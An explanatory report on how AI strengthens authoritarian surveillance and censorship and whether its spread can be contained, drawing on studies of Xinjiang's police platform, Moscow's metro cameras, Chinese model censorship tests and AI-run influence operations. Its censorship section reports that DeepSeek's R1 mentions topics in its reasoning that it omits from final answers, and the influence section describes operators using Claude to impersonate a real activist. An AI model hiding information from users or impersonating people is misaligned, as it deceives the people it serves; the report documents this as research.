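# The spread of powerful AI to authoritarian states and other actors, and whether it can be contained

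## The concern, its terms and the steps of the argument

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to watch, censor and police the people they rule. Face-recognition software linked to cameras picks individuals out of a crowd, and other programs search social media for signs of opposition. A few years ago China was the main user of such systems, but many more governments have them now. Anyone with enough computing power can also download and run general-purpose AI models that would have ranked among the best in the world a few months earlier.

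The concern combines a claim about repression with a claim about containment. The first is that powerful AI strengthens social control in authoritarian states. The second is that too many actors now have the technology for anyone to coordinate limits on it. An authoritarian state is one whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free elections and whose rulers face few independent checks. Social control is how a government monitors people, limits what they say and organise, and deters or punishes opposition.

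People often argue both that powerful AI would entrench dictators and that its spread can't be stopped, but either claim could be true without the other. A technology might entrench dictators and still be containable because it depends on a component that only one factory makes. Or it might be impossible to contain but help dictators little because their opponents use it too.

The worry about repression came first. Feldstein (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression*, argued that China was driving the spread of AI to authoritarian and illiberal governments. He described a Malaysian security force that had partnered with the Chinese company Yitu to give its officers face recognition, and a reported deal for another Chinese company, CloudWalk, to supply Zimbabwe's security services and build a national image database. Containment became prominent in 2023, when *The Coming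 Wave*, by Suleyman and Bhaskar, argued that almost every important technology gets cheaper and then spreads, and that stopping this one appeared impossible, though a later chapter is titled "Containment Must Be Possible". Mustafa Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, discussed both dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, that people sometimes refuse, and that AI would remove this limit. Suleyman and Amodei both sell the technology they warn about, which gives them inside knowledge and a commercial stake in how governments respond.

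### The argument in five steps

1. AI makes repression cheaper. Watching and censoring a population takes fewer people and less time.
2. The capability spreads. Other governments, companies and individuals buy it, download it, copy it or steal it.
3. Its spread raises the risk of misuse and changes who holds power, both between states and within them.
4. Restraint works only if nearly every capable actor joins. Whoever holds back alone loses ground to the rest.
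5. Therefore nobody can contain the technology.

In this report, diffusion is the spread of a technology to more users by any route, including sale, publication, copying and theft. Proliferation is the diffusion of a capability that can do serious harm, such as a program that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Containment means keeping a technology's spread and use within set limits. It does not refer to containing a country, as it did in the Cold War. Suleyman and Bhaskar use the word more broadly, to include the power to shut a technology down altogether. A rule that kept one type of chip out of one country for three years would partly succeed by the narrower definition but be nearly irrelevant by theirs. Coordinated restraint is an arrangement in which several actors each agree not to build, release or use something on condition that the others do the same. Verification is how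 they check on one another.

Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, argue that repression is getting cheaper and that the tools are spreading. They reason that AI lets security forces go through messages, bank records, location data and drone footage much faster than human staff could, and that states with fewer resources can afford to do the same as the price of running advanced models falls. They report that the average country's score for digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and that the number of countries above the average rose from 86 to 91. The count is weak evidence because the average itself moved. The rise in the average is better evidence, but the measure also includes internet shutdowns and disinformation, which governments can carry out without AI, so it doesn't show how much AI contributed.

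Feldstein and Joshi also describe protesters in Nepal and Bangladesh who used smartphones and social media to force their leaders from office. Making repression easier need not strengthen a government's control if opposition becomes easier too. Easier repression is not necessarily accurate either, because any system that searches for threats will produce false positives, flagging innocent people or harmless messages as dangerous.

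The argument also has a gap. Easier repression and wider misuse are reasons to want limits, but they don't show that limits must fail. That conclusion depends on the capability spreading and on limits needing nearly everyone to take part. It also depends on the often unstated assumption that at least one capable actor will refuse, and that its refusal will be enough to undo what the others have agreed.

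Amodei gives a small example of why a company might profit from refusing limits. Anthropic runs filters that block answers useful for making biological weapons, and on some of its models they account for close to 5% of the cost of serving users. A competitor that drops its filters saves that money, while everyone shares the added danger. Amodei is sceptical about most international cooperation on AI, but he thinks a worldwide limit might be achievable in this one area because dictators do not want bioterrorism either. If he is right, the unstated assumption is false for at least one use of AI, and anyone who says AI cannot be contained has to specify which uses they mean.

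### What AI capability consists of

To build a modern AI model, a developer gathers a very large amount of data, and skilled people design a program that learns from it. Thousands of specialised chips then run the program for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without repeating that work. The main ingredients are therefore chips, data, skilled people and weights, and they spread in very different ways.

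Chips are physical objects that are hard to make and easy to count. They supply compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models, mostly in large data centres. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. Ownership is nearly as concentrated as manufacturing. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, and five American companies held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei, China's best-known chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute in 2026 as the American company Nvidia.

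This scarcity makes export controls possible. An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending a listed item to foreign recipients or giving them access to it. Some chips are smuggled past these controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute by the end of 2025, although the range around that estimate is wide. Still, smugglers have to ship the chips in crates through ports, which limits how many they can move.

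General-purpose models and the surveillance systems used for repression need different kinds of data. General-purpose models learn largely from public web text, which developers in many countries can collect. Projections cited by Stanford HAI suggest that the supply of good human text could run out between 2026 and 2032, so careful selection is becoming more valuable. One openly released model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, matched a model nearly 90 times its size on several tests because its data were better chosen. Surveillance systems need data such as identity photographs, camera footage and phone locations. A government can collect these from its own population without a foreign supplier, as the image database in the Zimbabwean deal was meant to do.

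Skilled people move between employers and countries, and they publish their work. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but Stanford HAI found that the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017. China now leads in the number of research papers and citations, and its share of the hundred most-cited AI papers grew from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. A published method is available to every competent reader, and the leading companies have responded by publishing less. Of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's survey for 2025, 80 were released without their training code.

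A model's weights are a computer file, so copying them costs almost nothing, even though developing a leading model requires heavy spending on chips and salaries. A government that obtains the weights gets the result of the data, the expertise and the training run without needing any of them itself. It still needs chips to run the model, though far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

Distillation is a slower way to get much the same benefit without the file. A developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which costs much less than developing the same ability from scratch. In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei wrote that distillation cannot bring China level with the United States but can bring its best models to within a few months of the best American ones. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so the estimate comes from an interested party.

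### Closed and open-weight models

A developer chooses whether to publish a model's weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers, and customers send requests through an app or an API, which lets other software use the model. The developer can log those requests, refuse some of them and cut a customer off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download. Users can then run the model on their own machines and alter it, and the developer can no longer withdraw it or control its use. Some open-weight models carry licences that forbid certain uses, but these do not stop users who are willing to break them.

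Both forms are common. Stanford HAI found that 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were available through an API, and that the next most common form of release was open weights with no restrictions on use. The practical difference is large for a government that wants to automate censorship, because a foreign company that offers a closed model can notice this use and object to it, which it cannot do with an open-weight model.

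This does not prove that open weights do more harm than good. Open-weight models are free apart from the compute needed to run them, and researchers, small companies and dissidents can use them as freely as a censor can. In July 2026 many technology companies signed a letter supporting open weights, while US officials were reportedly considering banning American firms from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei agreed with the signatories about competition and customers' control, and denied ever having sought a ban, but he disputed their view that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. A rule about publishing weights would not cover a model that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry, which Amodei said might be the most dangerous kind.

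### Who has what in December 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The strongest models available to the public are American, and Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He finds dozens of companies in China building competitive models, from technology giants to the food-delivery firm Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

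The best open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on a common index as of 3 December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 368. The top open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level a closed American model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Other measures give somewhat different gaps; Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for early 2026. These figures cover only public models, and companies may have stronger unreleased ones.

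Few notable models come from outside these two countries. Stanford HAI credited the United States with 50 in 2025, China with 30 and South Korea with 5, while Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. Most other governments that want advanced AI have to buy access to it or download it. Some non-democratic states host large data centres, often built by companies from democracies. Amodei points out that a government could seize these centres and run frontier models on them, although that would not enable it to develop better ones.

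Whether "too many actors" have the technology therefore depends on which technology is meant. Only a few companies, in two countries, can build a model at or near the frontier. Many more governments and firms own enough chips to run a model that was at the frontier a few months ago, and nobody can take the weights back from them. A police force that wants to match faces against a watch list needs neither the ability to build such a model nor the chips to run one. The Malaysian and Zimbabwean deals date from 2018, before today's general-purpose models existed.

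## How AI surveillance works, from camera to police action

Before police can act on camera footage, they have to identify the person in it, find out what records other agencies hold on that person, and settle on a reason to treat them as a threat. An official usually reviews the case before police act. AI does much of the work at some of these steps and almost none at others, and a mistake made early tends to go uncorrected.

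The best-documented example is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where some 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published by Human Rights Watch in 2019. The organisation obtained a copy of the phone app that connects officials to the platform, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it. The copy dates from November 2017, and the researchers never connected to the central servers, so they could see what officials had to do but not how the central system selected targets.

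### From sensor to name

The platform collected data largely through cheap electronics and human labour, and cameras were only one source. "Wifi sniffers" picked up the identifying codes of nearby phones and computers, checkpoints logged people passing through, and gated housing estates and schools recorded their visitors. The platform also drew on electricity, petrol and parcel-delivery records. Officials typed in much of the rest. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 of them on regular visits to people's homes, and the app had fields for a resident's height, blood type and car colour.

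AI matters much more when police need to identify someone in an image. A face-recognition program converts a face into a string of numbers, compares it with the numbers for photographs on file, and reports a match when the two are similar enough. Someone has to set that threshold, and lowering it catches more wanted people but also produces more wrong matches. *The party's AI*, a report by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, credits advances in computer vision during the 2010s with making recognition reliable and letting police process enormous volumes of footage. Outside estimates generally put the number of surveillance cameras in China in the hundreds of millions, far more than people could watch.

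Police can also identify people without seeing their faces. At some Xinjiang checkpoints, machines known as "data doors" collected the serial numbers of people's phones as they walked through, without notifying them. A mask offers less protection when police can identify someone by their phone. In late 2022, people across China held up blank sheets of paper to protest against Covid lockdowns. Ryan and colleagues report that police traced and visited even protesters who had covered their faces and had no contact with officers that day.

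### Joining records and raising a flag

In Xinjiang, the surveillance platform linked records mainly by national identity number. When a driver bought petrol, the station read the car's number plate and the driver swiped an identity card. If the card belonged to someone other than the car's registered owner, the platform sent an alert. That comparison doesn't require machine learning. Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the platform seemed to run on simple rules of the form "if a, then b", though it couldn't establish whether the central system did anything more sophisticated. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), a comparison of six government and police AI systems, likewise describes advanced computer vision gathering the inputs and simple rules determining who was detained.

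The rules flagged ordinary behaviour. An official might receive an alert because someone used an unusual amount of electricity, stayed abroad "too long", switched to a phone registered to another person, or had a relative with a new phone number. The app also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

Joining records across agencies is harder than buying the equipment. Human Rights Watch found that an official answering an alert about a missing vehicle could choose "has gone out of Xinjiang" from a menu, which suggests that the platform was not linked to those in other provinces. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), an analysis of some 76,000 government procurement notices, judged the coordination of China's surveillance systems "partial at best" and their effectiveness uncertain. Procurement has since become more uniform, at least in the places that worry Beijing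 most. Kondi's *Monitoring the Frontier* (2026) found the same surveillance architecture in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. It used a collection of records that Tatlow and Feng's *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (2026) put at more than 300,000. Such records are good evidence of what police bought, but much weaker evidence that the purchases work together.

Even perfect matching can pick out the wrong people. Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) describes an app that police in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, forced residents to install. The app computed a short code from each file on a phone and looked for the same code on a police list of about 50,000 "violent and terrorist" items. Over nine months it ran nearly 11 million searches on 1.2 million phones and flagged about 1,400 phones. The app used exact matching, not AI, and would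 almost never confuse one file with another. Yet 57% of the roughly 1,000 files it found were common religious material, such as readings from the Quran, which the police list included. Better software can correct false positives that come from bad matches, but not those that come from a definition of "threat" that includes harmless people.

### Review and police action

The Xinjiang platform sent each alert to an official as an "investigative mission". If the alert was for high electricity use, the official visited, chose a reason from a menu (new appliances, building work, farming, no explanation) and recorded whether police should investigate further. Formally, this was the human review that should catch the platform's mistakes.

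Officials had little reason to catch errors, because the app scored them on how well they completed their tasks and the campaign that targeted residents also detained officials it considered disloyal. Ryan and colleagues say that early versions of the platform wrongly classed some people as high risk and that police had orders to follow it without question. One woman told Human Rights Watch that officers had found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He explained that phones came with it in the country where he lived, and she sent a receipt when the officers demanded one, but the authorities took him to a political education camp shortly afterwards.

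The Xinjiang Autonomous Regional Party Committee's leaked *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) reports that the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in four southern prefectures between 19 and 25 June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them (nearly two-thirds) to "education and training", the government's term for the camps, and placed 706 (fewer than 3%) in criminal detention. They put another 2,096 under preventive surveillance and could not yet detain 5,508. The Chinese government has said that no such documents or orders exist, but the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) says linguists and other experts verified the papers.

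The bulletin also lists reasons some checks had failed: people had moved away, phones were registered under false names, and some residents were using documents that belonged to other people or to the dead. The regional command called people who were difficult to check "risks within risks" and ordered officials to pursue them harder. A cautious police force would have treated these failures to identify people and join their records as reasons to doubt the alerts.

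Human Rights Watch later analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, one of the four prefectures. It said the list strongly suggested that the vast majority of people flagged by the platform were detained for lawful, non-violent behaviour.

When the platform recognised a listed person at a checkpoint, it could send officers instructions to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or make an immediate arrest. Other people weren't detained but could no longer move around. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim travelled freely for a week after his release from a police detention centre, until an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. Officers told him to stay away from public places and said the list changed every day. Automation makes this kind of punishment easy, because police can use alarms to restrict people's movements without trying or jailing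 them.

### What newer models have added

In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Mei (2026) finds that the Chinese Communist Party increasingly relies on what it calls "intelligentization", building AI into internal security work. Mei warns that this might create new vulnerabilities as it removes old ones. The changes are easiest to see in "city brains", control centres that combine data from a city's cameras, sensors and emergency calls.

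The centre in Shanghai's Pudong district opened in 2018 and had at least 290,000 cameras by 2021. Ryan and colleagues examined a 2023 contract for one town in the district. It required vision software that could spot illegally parked vehicles and raise an alarm when a crowd gathered, but didn't specify what sort of crowd. Unlike face recognition, crowd detection can alert police that a protest is forming before they know who is in it.

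Language models help mainly by joining records. Unlike older systems, which needed tidy tables, they can also take in written reports and case notes. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that its city brain had added DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, to help process data, and many local police bureaus made similar announcements that year. Police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, wrote that their version could analyse suspects' movements and vehicle features. Ryan and colleagues judged these uses to be at an early stage. They also caution that vendors and officials both gain by exaggerating, so some of the capabilities may be marketing. The same caution applies to the cameras described in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026), which firms at a Beijing exhibition in June said could measure a suspect's vital signs and even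 "core motivation".

The change in human review has the clearest consequences. Shanghai prosecutors use a case-handling system that recommends whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. Prosecutors still decide, but one who wants to drop a case against the recommendation has to explain why and complete an approval form for a superior, so following it is easier. Another Shanghai system, known as 206, is used to help decide who stays in custody before trial, based on more than 50 variables that include a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Two academics with inside access found that prosecutors told defendants the result without disclosing the data, the model or its accuracy, so defence lawyers had no way to show that the result was wrong.

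### Moscow's metro and Iran's streets

Russia's best-known system is Sfera, which performs facial recognition in the Moscow metro. Sania and colleagues describe it as a modernisation project that officials presented as a way to speed up payment. It also draws on passport and local-government databases. By 2022 police had used Sfera to identify and detain 141 people for their part in protests. Many Muscovites who had protested before also said that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, when no new protest had begun. Such arrests require only a list of past protesters, a calendar and a camera at the ticket barrier, even though they look like prediction.

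The Moscow metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin after he staged a one-man demonstration in 2019, and he took his case to the European Court of Human Rights. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes his 2023 victory as a landmark ruling that mass facial recognition without strict legal safeguards violates the right to privacy. The court could still hear his complaint because he had filed it before Russia left the court's jurisdiction in September 2022. The precedent binds the remaining member countries, but in Russia a 2022 law on biometric data exempts the police and intelligence services.

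After the protests that began in 2022, Iran's government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the dress code requiring them to cover their hair and bodies. The offence is visible, so the software doesn't have to infer anyone's beliefs or plans. Many women kept defying the code. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that the cameras could not stop the mass uprising of January 2026 either, and that the government survived it by killing protesters, perhaps more than thirty thousand.

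Democracies have many of these systems too. Sania and colleagues found that British police have wide discretion over how they use facial-recognition vans, and that American officers often give vague reasons for searching a national network of number-plate cameras. Amsterdam built a program to detect welfare fraud that wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than others. The city scrapped it after bias audits exposed the problem, but no comparable check has stopped the Xinjiang platform or Sfera.

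### The arithmetic of false alarms

Moscow's police were searching for known people, which Anastasopoulos and Lian treat as a different task from picking unknown opponents out of a population. The distinction matters when police check an alert. An officer who stops a suspected fugitive can compare an identity card with the photograph on file and let a lookalike go within minutes. In 2020 a newspaper of China's Ministry of Public Security reported that Hangzhou police had arrested a man 17 minutes after a camera matched him to a known fugitive. If an alert instead flags someone who might organise a protest next year, the officer has no record that could confirm it and can only gather more hints of the sort that produced the alert.

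The number of false alarms depends on how rare the threats are. Let p be the share of the population who are real threats, s the share of threats that the system flags, and f the share of innocent people it flags by mistake. Then:

share of flagged people who are real threats = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Anastasopoulos and Lian consider a population of one million that contains ten real threats, and a system that is 99% accurate. If it is equally accurate for threats and innocent people, the system flags 9.9 of the ten threats on average. It also flags 1% of the 999,990 innocent people, or about 10,000, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a real threat. For half of the people it flags to be real threats, the system could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 100,000.

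The result reverses when the behaviour is common. Suppose that one woman in ten breaks a dress code and cameras classify 99% of cases correctly. Among a million women, they would raise 99,000 true alarms and 9,000 false ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be correct. The government would then have difficulty finding enough police to act on them.

### The calibration dilemma

Any system that scores people for risk needs a threshold above which police treat someone as dangerous. Anastasopoulos and Lian call the choice of threshold "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". If rulers lower it, they catch more opponents but punish more innocent people, who may turn against them. If they raise it, they provoke less anger but miss more opponents. Human checks reduce errors but lose some of the speed that made AI attractive.

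Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is the health code that China used during the pandemic. An app showed each person's status as green, yellow or red, and a red code could confine someone to home. Some people received red codes without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. In 2022, a corruption scandal at rural banks in Henan province cut depositors off from their savings. When depositors wanted to travel to protest, local officials reportedly stopped them by turning their codes red. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that grievances like these built up until protests broke out that November. In December the government lifted most restrictions while detaining some of the protesters. They call this swing from tight to loose "threshold whiplash".

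The Henan case is good evidence of abuse, but it reveals little about calibration because it didn't involve a faulty threshold. Officials changed the codes of people they had already chosen, and they could have done the same with a more accurate system. The wider episode fits the theory better, but the codes were one grievance among several. People were also angry about the lockdowns themselves, and the economy was under strain.

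### Whether better AI can remove it

The arithmetic of rare events depends on error rates, which can fall. Anastasopoulos and Lian claim that the dilemma will outlast any improvement in AI, and they write that "no amount of processing power" can change this arithmetic, which is too strong if taken literally. Suppose police in the million-person example put everyone flagged through a second check that is also 99% accurate, and then a third, and that each check's errors are independent of the others'.

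| Checks passed | Real threats still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Share who are real threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two | 9.8 | about 100 | 9% |
| Three | 9.7 | about 1 | 91% |

Three such checks would come close to the perfect police state that Anastasopoulos and Lian call "mathematically out of reach", but only if their errors were independent. A second program that reads the same phone records will often be misled by the same borrowed SIM card. Suppose that one in ten of the first 10,000 false alarms has a cause that fools every later check, and that each check clears 90% of the others. Two checks would then leave about 1,090 innocent people flagged, and further checks could never bring the total below 1,000. Language models could review 10,000 files far faster than officers could, but their value as reviewers is limited because they would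 be reading the same files that raised the alarms.

Two of Anastasopoulos and Lian's other reasons are stronger than the arithmetic. First, people change their behaviour once they learn what attracts attention. They leave phones at home, invent new slang or, as in Hong Kong, carry umbrellas and laser pointers to defeat cameras. A model trained on past dissidents then relies on habits that current dissidents have dropped. Second, the data pass through officials who fear their superiors and want to please them. Some hide unrest and others exaggerate threats to appear vigilant, and more computing power doesn't correct their false reports.

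Police can reduce false alarms without better AI by searching a smaller group. If all ten threats are among 10,000 people who have protested before, a single check that is 99% accurate produces about 100 false alarms instead of 10,000. Moscow's holiday arrests worked this way. But the method misses anyone who has never protested before, so it suits a government that fears its known critics more than a sudden mass movement.

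The dilemma also assumes that punishing innocent people harms the ruler. A ruler who can confine false alarms to a minority that cannot push back has much less need to calibrate. In Xinjiang, the authorities sent more than 15,000 people to camps in a week based on the platform's alerts, and the regional command complained that officials had not been thorough enough. Official documents there said that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken". Health codes and lockdowns, by contrast, affected the whole country, including the Han Chinese majority, and the government eventually gave way.

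## How AI is used to read, censor and shape what people say

Cameras and checkpoints show police where people go, but to find out what people think, a government has to read what they write. Until recently, there was far too much writing for officials to read, but language models have largely solved that problem.

### From word lists to meaning

A keyword filter blocks any post that contains a term on a banned list. Chinese platforms have used such lists for two decades, and their users get round them by swapping a banned word for one that sounds the same, posting a photograph of the text, or complaining about the president through a story about an emperor. The filter also blocks harmless messages, because it can't tell a post about the Tiananmen killings of 4 June 1989 from one about a birthday on 4 June.

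An operator can describe in ordinary language what to look for, and a language model will label each post based on the whole message. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported on an unsecured database of about 133,000 Chinese texts for a model to sort in this way. The instructions gave top priority to sensitive material on politics, social life and the military, and covered satire that uses historical figures to comment on current ones. A list of banned terms would be unlikely to catch one of the texts, which centred on the saying "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter", about followers deserting a leader who has lost power.

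The exact origin of the leaked dataset is unknown, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, predicted that a model trained on such instructions would make information control more efficient and more fine-grained. The dataset is evidence of what someone wanted a model to catch, but not of how often the model caught it.

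### From a flagged post to a penalty

Chinese law holds platforms responsible for what their users post, so a company usually acts before the state does. Its software publishes posts that look safe, blocks those that look clearly forbidden and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers. Ryan and colleagues read more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that AI now does much of the scanning and deleting, but that companies still hire people to make political and cultural judgements. A reviewer can delete a post, hide it from other users, suspend the account or report it to the police. Platforms must check users' identities, usually through a phone number, so police seldom need to work out who wrote a post.

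Posts on foreign platforms take more work to censor. OpenAI's February 2026 report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish internal status reports. The user described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman in China whom officers suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. The user also wrote that officers might make false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord. OpenAI matched some of the user's claims to online activity but could not check what happened offline.

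### The price of reading everything

Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and providers charge by the token. If a billion people each sent 50 messages a day, averaging 30 tokens per message, they would produce 1.5 trillion tokens a day. At $0.10 per million tokens, a government would pay $150,000 a day, or about $55 million a year, to have a model read every message.

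Each additional cent in the price per million tokens adds about $5.5 million a year. DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens of new input for V3.2, an open-weight model from late 2025. At that price, the bill would be about $153 million a year. The model's instructions and answers would add to it. Sending 300 tokens of instructions with every message would mean ten times as many tokens as the message itself, but DeepSeek charged a tenth of the normal price for repeated input.

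| Item | Tokens a day | Price per million tokens | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1.5 trillion | $0.28 | $153 million |
| Repeated instructions | 15 trillion | $0.028 | $153 million |
| A two-token label for each message | 0.1 trillion | $0.42 | $15 million |
| Total | 16.6 trillion | | about $320 million |

That is about 32 cents per person per year. Human reviewers would cost more. If the model flags one message in a thousand, people must review 50 million messages a day. If each reviewer handles 1,000 messages a day, the government needs 50,000 reviewers, and at $10,000 a year each, their wages come to $500 million a year. The calibration dilemma applies here too, since flagging fewer messages would save money but miss more criticism.

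The calculation also leaves out context. "Well done, as always" may be sincere or sarcastic depending on what came before it, and a model that rereads the previous 20 messages each time processes many times as much text. Voice messages and video would require still more processing.

The most important omission is access to the messages. The owner of WeChat, China's main messaging app, can read users' messages because the app does not use end-to-end encryption, which would make them readable only on the sender's and recipient's devices. A government whose citizens use WhatsApp or Signal can't buy that access from an AI company, so it has to block the app or get into people's phones. Where messages do travel unencrypted, tools to collect them are getting easier to build. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a single consultant for Mali's security authorities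 who used Claude to build a platform that could intercept communications on all the country's mobile networks.

### Chinese rules for what a model may say

A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public also has to control what the chatbot writes. Under the Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, output must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite subversion or undermine national unity. If a public chatbot could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also complete a security assessment and register details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Companies whose recommendation algorithms could have such effects have had to register since March 2022. The 2023 measures exempt organisations that use a model without offering it to the public.

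A technical standard issued in February 2024 turned these phrases into a test. The developer compiles at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, plus at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The model has to refuse at least 95% of that second set. The developer also compiles at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and national heroes, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. A developer therefore can't pass by making its model refuse every political question. The model has to give acceptable answers, which a researcher who counts only refusals will miss.

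### What tests of Chinese models found

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models in Chinese and English. DeepSeek's model refused 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama each refused fewer than 3%.

Chinese developers differ widely in how much their models censor. *R1dacted* (2025) tested Alibaba's QwQ-32B on 10,030 prompts selected because DeepSeek's R1 censored them. QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13, mostly about Tiananmen. Selecting prompts this way exaggerates the gap between the two models, but 13 is still very few. The count also leaves out answers that recite the official position, since those are not refusals.

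*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for this less visible kind of censorship. The researchers sent 646 politically sensitive prompts to R1, nearly all on topics written in Chinese, and compared the model's written reasoning with its final answers. References to government accountability and civic mobilisation often appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. A user who reads only the answer sees no sign that anything is missing. Fergus Ryan, who co-wrote the Australian report on China's AI, called the state's use of generative AI "informational gaslighting" in CIVICUS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026).

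CAISI, a US government testing centre, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. The centre belongs to a rival government and itself decided which narratives were misleading.

Some of R1's censorship is in its online service, and the rest is in the model's weights. The service sometimes returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk", which users can avoid by downloading the weights and running the model themselves. R1 normally reasons at length before it answers, but *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) reports that it skipped this step in 96% of the refusals examined. Skipping the reasoning was a sign of refusal more than a cause of it, since R1 refused only 3 of 100 queries when the researchers forced it to skip that step. The American company Perplexity retrained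 R1 to remove the censorship, and the full version answered freely, but refusals reappeared in a compressed version that runs on cheaper hardware.

Other countries' models also refuse political questions. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested 14 models with questions about political figures in six languages. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian, and Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. Some answers counted as refusals only because the model didn't know the politician, so the rates overstate deliberate censorship.

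### AI-run influence operations

An influence operation is a campaign to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. AI companies find some of these operations on their own services and grade them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from One (content confined to a single community on one platform) to Six. The companies choose which cases to publish, and they can't see operations that run on downloaded models.

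OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026, covers a Russian and an Iranian campaign. The company rated them 4 and 5, and *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they were the first it considered high-impact. The Iranian operators invented journalists and placed their articles in real news outlets. The Russians set up a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They used ChatGPT to help forge leaked documents. However, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) notes that much of the centre's published work was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

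Anthropic's September report describes nine operations, most of which drew little or no genuine engagement. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and Anthropic gave the result a rating of Two. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic reached a rating of Four by writing for a real radio station. The operators also included people linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, who had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live conversations with his contacts in his name.

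Several less successful campaigns relied only on websites or fake accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a supposed expert institute in Israel whose "sovereignty" index made Russia look good. It apparently reached small audiences. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two Chinese campaigns, one of which blamed AI data centres for high electricity bills. Neither gained much genuine engagement. OpenAI has a commercial interest in how the public sees data centres, although its report says the campaign drew on concerns Americans already had.

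The February report contains the best evidence on what determines reach. A Russian operator generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six different accounts posted six of them. One tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, received more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, received 57. AI had made the text easy to produce, but the operators still needed accounts with large followings to spread it widely.

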